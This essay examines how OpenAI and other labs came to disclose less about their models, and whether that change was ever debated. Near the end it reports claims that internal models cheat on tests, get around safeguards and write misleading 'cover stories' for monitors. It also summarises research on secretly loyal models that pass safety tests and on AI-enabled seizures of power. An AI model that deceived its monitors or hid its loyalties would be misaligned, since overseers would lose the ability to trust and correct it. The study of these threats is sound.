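European law brought back some disclosure about training data, including for OpenAI's best models. The EU's AI Act requires companies offering general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official form. OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the form's highest range for every type of material: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video.

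OpenAI also disclosed that it had crawled the web for training material from about March 2013 to May 2026. It had also used conversations from products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' privacy settings, and material it generated with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI had said much less publicly about GPT-4's data, and Sutskever defended that secrecy in 2023 by calling training data a form of technology. The law therefore made OpenAI reveal some of what it had considered a trade secret.

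The form still allows vague answers. The highest ranges have no upper limit, so Astra could have been trained on 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion. OpenAI named just one large public dataset, Common Crawl. In the field for the most relevant website domains, it listed types of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources. When asked whether it had commercial licences from copyright holders, it chose "other" rather than "yes" or "no" and described "broad partnerships". The GPT-3 paper, by contrast, reported that English Wikipedia supplied 3 percent of the training examples.

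The AI Act also requires companies to document a model's architecture and number of weights for the authorities, who can request the information, and for businesses that build the model into their own products. Some details, such as training compute, go only to the authorities. This is close to the greater role for independent third parties that Whittlestone argued for in 2023. A regulator can examine the facts without handing them to competitors. But companies do not have to publish this documentation, so it does not directly help an outside researcher who wants to explain a failure.

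California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They may remove trade secrets from these documents, and they do not have to publish a model's size, training method or weights. The law therefore requires the kind of risk disclosure that OpenAI had been expanding since GPT-4, but lets developers withhold most of the information that labs had stopped publishing.

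### Pachocki's figures of November 2026

OpenAI made one important disclosure that no law required. On November 22, 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of how well each generation of its models predicts text on the company's website. Such figures are normally closely guarded, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

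The measure is called log-perplexity, and it is the average error in predicting the next token. For a text of N tokens, it is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would score 0. Perplexity itself is e raised to the power L, and describes how many equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between.

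In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gave a log perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If he used natural logarithms, as in the formula, these values are equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens for GPT-3.5 and 2.5 for GPT-4. He associated this small difference with a large change in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, while GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models developed what he called transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) adds that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems, and that OpenAI expects further abilities to emerge between 0.68 and 0.7.

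Pachocki wanted labs to agree on limits, based partly on this measure, and not to cross them until they had better ways to monitor their models. He thought AI might help discover major improvements in training as soon as 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and he doubted that safety research would keep up. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

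When Sutskever explained OpenAI's secrecy in 2023, he ranked competition above safety. Pachocki reversed that order. He accepted that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He also gave safety as a reason to publish, whereas OpenAI had predicted in its Charter that safety would lead it to publish less.

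OpenAI may also have gained from the post, because the figures advertise its rapid progress in 2026 and put pressure on rivals to publish their own figures. But the post also gave competitors information they could not easily have learned otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for publishing despite the real disadvantage to itself and called on Anthropic and Google to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had accused OpenAI in 2024 of discouraging research on risks, also thanked it and wrote that it had shared more than Anthropic.

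OpenAI still withheld what an outsider would need to repeat the measurement or reproduce the models. It published a score for each model but not the weights, architecture, training data or amount of compute used. It tested the models on its own private code, so other labs can't measure their models on the same material and independent researchers can't check OpenAI's results.

The figures also cover only part of a model's ability, because they describe pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and not the later training that teaches it to reason. Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that period came from later training, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed it. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledged this problem and also that nobody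 knows the lowest score a model could reach.

Models are hard to compare even on the same text, because they may divide it into different tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its average error per token is 0.90. If the other divides it into 900 longer tokens, its average is 1.00, so it looks worse. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, suspected that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI could settle part of this by publishing the error per character, which does not depend on how the text is divided.

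### The dispute over mathematical results

In autumn 2026, OpenAI also faced complaints about a model the public could not use. On September 8 it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. It then announced that an internal model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, without saying which ones or when it would release the proofs. Some mathematicians objected that they could not assess claims without seeing the mathematics, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

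OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on October 6. It had given a model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. It also published estimates of the computing power used and summaries of some of the model's reasoning. Disclosing the number of problems attempted was useful because readers who see only successes can't tell how often a model fails. But OpenAI did not name the model and, according to International Business Times, left out the prompts. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a few lines from the standard prompt and notes that three manuscripts have since been withdrawn.

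Mathematicians disagreed about what OpenAI should have done instead. An independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which OpenAI had consulted, wanted labs to publish all the prompts and the models' reasoning. It also opposed testing closed models on hard research problems at all, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejected the release itself and called the publication of so many files at once a demonstration of power, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. OpenAI could have met the demand for prompts by publishing more, but the other objections were about who was doing mathematics and how fast.

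An academic who was working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work for its Navier–Stokes solution. OpenAI denied it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The accusation was especially hard to settle because the training data was secret, so outsiders who read the proof could not check where its ideas came from.

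The complaint about slow release grew stronger on October 26, when OpenAI announced three more results but published the model's work on only two. For the third, OpenAI claimed that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, rests on sound mathematical foundations. This would settle part of another famous prize problem, but OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a "shepherding committee" of five physicists decided what to do with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that many mathematicians criticised the labs' secrecy at a meeting at the Royal Society in London on October 29.

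The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. This is reasonable, because checking more than a thousand pages could waste months of other experts' time. Even the Navier–Stokes solution had caused confusion, although OpenAI had supplied a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean version did not match the written paper. Hansen thought the Lean version was probably a valid solution anyway, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

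But caution about errors is a better reason to delay the announcement than to announce the result and withhold the proof. Experts can check a mathematical proof without knowing the model's weights, data or training method, which is unusual for the output of a secret model. By keeping this proof private, OpenAI asked mathematicians to trust a claim they could otherwise have checked.

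## Whether the change was ever debated as a whole

People argued about openness at almost every step. Researchers objected to the staged release of GPT-2, journalists questioned Sutskever about GPT-4, and mathematicians complained about the withheld Yang–Mills proof. These disputes over individual decisions don't necessarily mean that anyone debated the overall move toward secrecy.

A debate about the whole change would have to meet four conditions. Participants would compare the original practice with the final one, or at least with a clear description of where the lab was heading. Leaders would give their real reasons, including commercial ones. Staff who worked under the publication rules would take part, and someone involved would have the power to reverse course. Such a debate could still end in a decision to publish less.

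| Occasion | Start compared with end | Real reasons stated | Affected staff included | Power to reverse course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting of OpenAI's Charter, to 2018 | Only as a vague forecast | Safety, but not competition | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom's paper, 2017 | In theory, for an imaginary project | Effects on the world, not on a lab's business | A few commented on drafts | No |
| Work on publication norms after GPT-2, 2019–21 | No | Mainly the risk of harm | Some researchers | No |
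| Argument over open weights, from 2023 | For weights only | Safety and competition | Few in public | Yes |
| Musk v. OpenAI, 2026 | Partly | Disputed | Mostly leaders and former directors | Yes, but the claims failed on timing |
| Argument over internal-only models, 2026 | Apparently not | Safety, though staff suspect profit matters too | Yes | Only the executives |

### The drafting of the Charter

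OpenAI came closest to debating the change as a whole before it had restricted any of its main models. OpenAI says it refined the strategy in its Charter over two years before publishing the document in April 2018. In a 2019 interview, Brockman said that OpenAI had spent about a year compiling the Charter and had talked at length with employees, who often objected that something was going in the wrong direction. He said staff also took him, Altman or Sutskever aside all the time.

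If Brockman is right, the drafting involved both the affected staff and the people who could change course. But he was a founder describing his own company. He emphasized the tension that OpenAI wanted to raise billions of dollars and compete to build AGI while remaining willing to help someone else build it. His account does not establish whether employees also argued about publishing less.

Employees outside the January 2016 email thread also had no obvious way of knowing that Sutskever and Musk had already agreed that OpenAI need not share its science. The founders were concerned about money and competition too. By OpenAI's account, they decided in late 2017 to create a for-profit company, and Musk wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. In early February 2018 he forwarded an email proposing that OpenAI use Tesla as its "cash cow", and commented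 that no other path had any hope of matching Google. Two months later, OpenAI gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing less.

The drafting was therefore a real consultation, but it concerned a forecast. Nobody in 2018 could weigh the harm of withholding training data, model sizes and methods against the benefits, because OpenAI had not said it would withhold them.

### Bostrom's argument about when to close

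Outsiders began arguing about openness even earlier. In August 2016 Krakovna noted that people had discussed it a lot over the past year and disagreed about it both inside and outside the AI safety community. Bostrom made the most thorough contribution.

He worried mainly that sharing methods would leave the leading lab with too small a lead. Suppose a lab has built a very advanced AI and needs six more months to make it safe. If its rivals are a year behind, it can take that time. If they have the same algorithms and are weeks behind, it may have to either skip the safety work or let a less careful lab overtake it. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

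Bostrom also saw that secrecy favours large groups, and he illustrated this with a simple model. Building the AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has found a given idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), while a group of *n* researchers who share everything with each other has found it with probability q = 1 − e^(−rny). The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely as the lone researcher to have all the ideas.

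If each researcher finds a given idea at a rate of 0.1 per year, a lone researcher has about a 9.5% chance of finding it within a year, and a group of ten has about a 63% chance. When everyone else's results are public and only one idea is missing, the group is between six and seven times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. When nobody publishes and each side must find three ideas itself, the group is about 290 times as likely. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, but it helps explain why a large lab might gain more from general secrecy than a small one.

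He also described something close to the course that OpenAI later took. A project could start out open, he wrote, and close when the technology became dangerous, gaining the early benefits of openness while avoiding the later drawbacks. But if a lab keeps the option of closing, its present openness is not a credible promise to share advanced AI later. People who joined or funded OpenAI because it was open therefore could not rely on it to stay open.

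Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind commented on Bostrom's paper, as did Miles Brundage, who later helped write OpenAI's publication policies. So some people with influence over the labs knew the argument. But Bostrom himself had no power over any lab. He asked which policy would be best for the world and deliberately left out the private advantages and disadvantages for individual developers, which excluded the motive Sutskever put first in 2023. He did warn that most groups probably consider themselves exceptionally altruistic and careful, whether or not they are, and could use this belief to justify keeping outsiders away.

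### Publication norms after GPT-2

The staged release of GPT-2 made this theoretical discussion practical. According to CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was damaging academic norms of openness, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop new ones. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, reported in October 2019 that some critics accused OpenAI of betraying its core mission and suggested the name "ClosedAI".

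The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition that includes companies and civil society groups, organised much of the discussion that followed. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes a dinner that the Partnership held with OpenAI in early March 2019, where guests considered whether labs could review risky research before publishing it. Two workshops in May 2020 involved more people and contributed to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020).

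Two years of such meetings produced the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), but participants had not reached a consensus. Some researchers thought the consequences of their work were not their responsibility, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do. Even those who agreed on the aim disagreed strongly about how to balance open inquiry against possible harm.

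The Partnership on AI concentrated on publication and mostly left aside funding and product development. It listed the differences between academic and industrial norms as a topic for further work. Its recommendations were therefore more relevant to researchers with risky papers than to companies with valuable products. Yet by May 2021 OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for eleven months. In August 2019 OpenAI had expected staged release and sharing with partners to become a key foundation of responsible publication, but it never scheduled a release of GPT-3's weights.

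The Partnership on AI recommended that researchers report the computing resources they had used, because this would help others anticipate the consequences of the work. But two years later, OpenAI cited safety as one of its reasons for not disclosing GPT-4's training compute.

### The argument over open weights

The next public argument was about open model weights. It grew after Meta released Llama in February 2023, and governments took part. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked the public whether the government should restrict open weights. That July it recommended monitoring the risks instead of imposing restrictions.

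This argument over weights involved powerful people and covered both safety and competition, but weights are only one of the eight disclosure items. Even if every lab published its weights, outsiders could still know little about the training data, as the low transparency scores of Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba suggest.

The burden of proof had also shifted. In 2019 OpenAI had to explain why it was withholding weights, whereas by 2024 the agency was considering whether developers should be free to publish them. There was good reason to ask, because models had become more capable, but the question presupposed that closed models were the norm.

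Altman came closer than anyone else to reopening the original decision. In 2025 he passed judgment on many years of the policy when he spoke of being on the wrong side of history, and he had the power to change it. But OpenAI remained secretive about its best models after it released gpt-oss, and it has not published any internal debate that led to the release.

### The trial of 2026

Musk's lawsuit put OpenAI's founding promises before a court that could have acted on them. During a three-week trial in Oakland, his lawyer Steven Molo argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to open sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI's side, replied that Musk had given his $38 million without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce.

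The nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. One of Musk's lawyers said they would appeal.

A decision on the merits might not have settled much about publishing either. Musk's main complaint was that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business. He wanted up to $150 billion returned to OpenAI's nonprofit, both men removed, and the for-profit company dismantled. Michigan Public mentions no demand that OpenAI publish its research again. Musk was also poorly placed to defend open publication, given his reply to Sutskever in 2016 and his ownership of a rival lab.

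Staff as a group had little part in the trial, but two former OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified about the board's decision to dismiss Altman in 2023. AP reports no testimony from them about whether the board had ever reviewed what OpenAI published.

The ground for dismissal suggests that gradual change is hard to challenge in court. According to Michigan Public, the verdict indicated that the jurors thought Musk had noticed the conduct he complained of more than three years before he sued in 2024. An early step may give someone too little to sue over, and the deadline may pass before later steps make the case stronger.

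### The argument over internal-only models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) reported that people at both companies were debating whether to go further and stop releasing the companies' most capable models, using them only internally. Some thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates.

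The employees' main reason was safety. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model may find ways to cheat, including by getting around its safeguards. Sources also told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Insiders disagreed about whether researchers could solve these problems.

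Affected staff take part in this argument, and the stated reason is serious. But employees of several labs feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and only the executives can decide. Mills describes three options, which are releasing the next model, keeping it inside the company, and not training it. All three start from the practice of 2026, in which outsiders use a lab's models but do not learn how it built them. Nobody in her account compares that practice with the one of 2015.

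Yet the proposed step could be larger than some of the earlier ones. On the eight-item count, GPT-6 Astra scores 3.5, and a model that a lab trained and used without telling anyone would score zero. The labs have not gone that far, and the public has learned of some internal models through their results. Mills mentions an Anthropic mathematician who used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

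Keeping a model inside a company stops customers from misusing it, but staff could still misuse it, and it could still escape its controls. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility covered its own use of models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

### A policy, a private plan or drift

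OpenAI's history supports three readings. The most favourable is that the company debated the whole change in 2018 and then carried it out. It consulted its staff and forecast in its Charter, published that April, that it would share less. Anyone who joined later could have read the Charter first. On this reading, OpenAI did not need to debate the change again in 2020 or 2023.

OpenAI's later conduct only partly matches its forecast, which did not list competition as a reason to publish less. OpenAI also predicted that sharing safety and policy research would become more important. It did publish longer accounts of its models' risks, but Brundage and Kokotajlo complained of growing limits on that kind of research.

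A less favourable reading is that the founders planned from the start to close the lab and kept this from their recruits. The best evidence for this is Sutskever's email of January 2016. Three of the four people on that thread, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, were still leading OpenAI when it withheld GPT-4's details. Competition was also a motive before the company existed. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

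But wanting to beat Google is a reason to build AI, which is different from planning to withhold it. The GPT-3 paper is hard to reconcile with such a plan, because it had enough detail to help Meta build a similar model. OpenAI may have published something to attract researchers, but it could have impressed them with much less detail.

The third reading is that labs drifted into treating competition, alongside safety, as a reason for secrecy, without anyone newly deciding that they should. The order of OpenAI's explanations fits this well. It cited safety and security in 2018, the misuse of GPT-2 in 2019, revenue alongside misuse in 2020, and competition ahead of safety in 2023. Each new reason was close to one that people had already accepted. No public document records a decision that commercial advantage was enough to justify secrecy.

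Still, several people clearly made decisions. Brundage helped write successive versions of the publication policy, the directors probably approved the text that replaced the open-source clause, and Sutskever could explain the reversal as soon as a journalist asked. Some people were therefore paying attention, but the change could have happened by drift anyway, because people can revise a rule carefully while comparing each draft only with the last. The engineers Vaughan studied also followed formal procedures.

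OpenAI's handling of fairly harmless information helps to show which reading is right. If OpenAI had been applying the safety policy in its Charter, it could have kept publishing whatever was safe to share. It withheld even the smallest versions of GPT-3 and a basic list of GPT-4's data sources, which counts against the first reading. The detail in the GPT-3 paper counts against a private plan. Drift fits both facts, although OpenAI's leaders had accepted the general direction by 2016. The drift was in what they withheld and which reasons they considered sufficient for withholding it. This applies only to OpenAI, since Google announced its new rule at a meeting and Anthropic kept capabilities research private from early on.

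The successive drafts of OpenAI's publication policy and the accompanying messages would be much better evidence. A draft from before 2020 that set out the later restrictions would support the claim that OpenAI planned them privately. A safety assessment for each withheld item would support the claim that it followed its announced policy. If the policy instead drifted, one draft would probably add competition as a consideration and the next would keep it without comment.

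### Whether staff would notice a covert seizure of control

The history of publishing at AI labs may seem to suggest that staff would also fail to notice if their leaders used AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how a small group might seize power this way. Coups have traditionally needed many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. Advanced AI could replace those people with systems that obey one leader.

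Davidson and his colleagues describe two further dangers that could begin inside a lab. Its leaders could train models to be secretly loyal to them, so that the models pass safety tests and later act on the leaders' behalf. Or a few senior people could reserve the systems best at hacking, persuasion and strategy for their own use. Secrecy within the lab makes both easier, because fewer employees can examine how colleagues trained a model or see what others are using it for.

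The labs' decisions to publish less are a poor test of whether staff would detect a covert plot to seize control. Each major release decision was public, and anyone who opened the GPT-4 report could see that it omitted the model's size. Each also had defensible reasons, which many employees may have accepted after thinking about them. A covert plot would be neither public nor defensible. An employee who found a hidden loyalty in a model would know something was wrong even without remembering the norms of 2015.

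Staff have also reacted strongly to things much less serious than a coup. OpenAI employees pressed their company to distance itself from a political group, and Balesni and his colleagues objected to model designs that would make reasoning harder to monitor. So the publishing record gives no good reason to think that employees would tolerate a coup they knew about, though it provides very little evidence about whether they would discover one.

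The habit of judging only the latest step may carry over to preparations for a seizure of power, because they could look ordinary. Suppose a lab keeps its best model internal because it cannot yet make the model safe for customers. Later it limits the model to a small team because it fears leaks. Then the team's leaders start approving their own uses of it because nobody else has clearance. Each step has a respectable reason and changes little, and the people taking it may mean no harm. But together the steps give a few people exclusive access to a very powerful system, with nobody checking what they do.

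The argument Mills reports is about the first of these steps. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that labs share their most capable systems with several independent parties and check models for secret loyalties. Sharing these systems conflicts with limiting access to a dangerous model to as few people as possible, although a lab could admit a small number of outside inspectors without releasing the model to the public. Anthropic has taken a step toward this by agreeing to give METR's staff employee-like access, but that access excludes the architecture.

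An employee in this example would see that the list of people with access had shrunk by comparing it with the first list, but could miss the change by comparing it only with last month's. The OpenAI employees known to have compared the company's publishing with its founding ideals mostly did so anonymously or after they had left.
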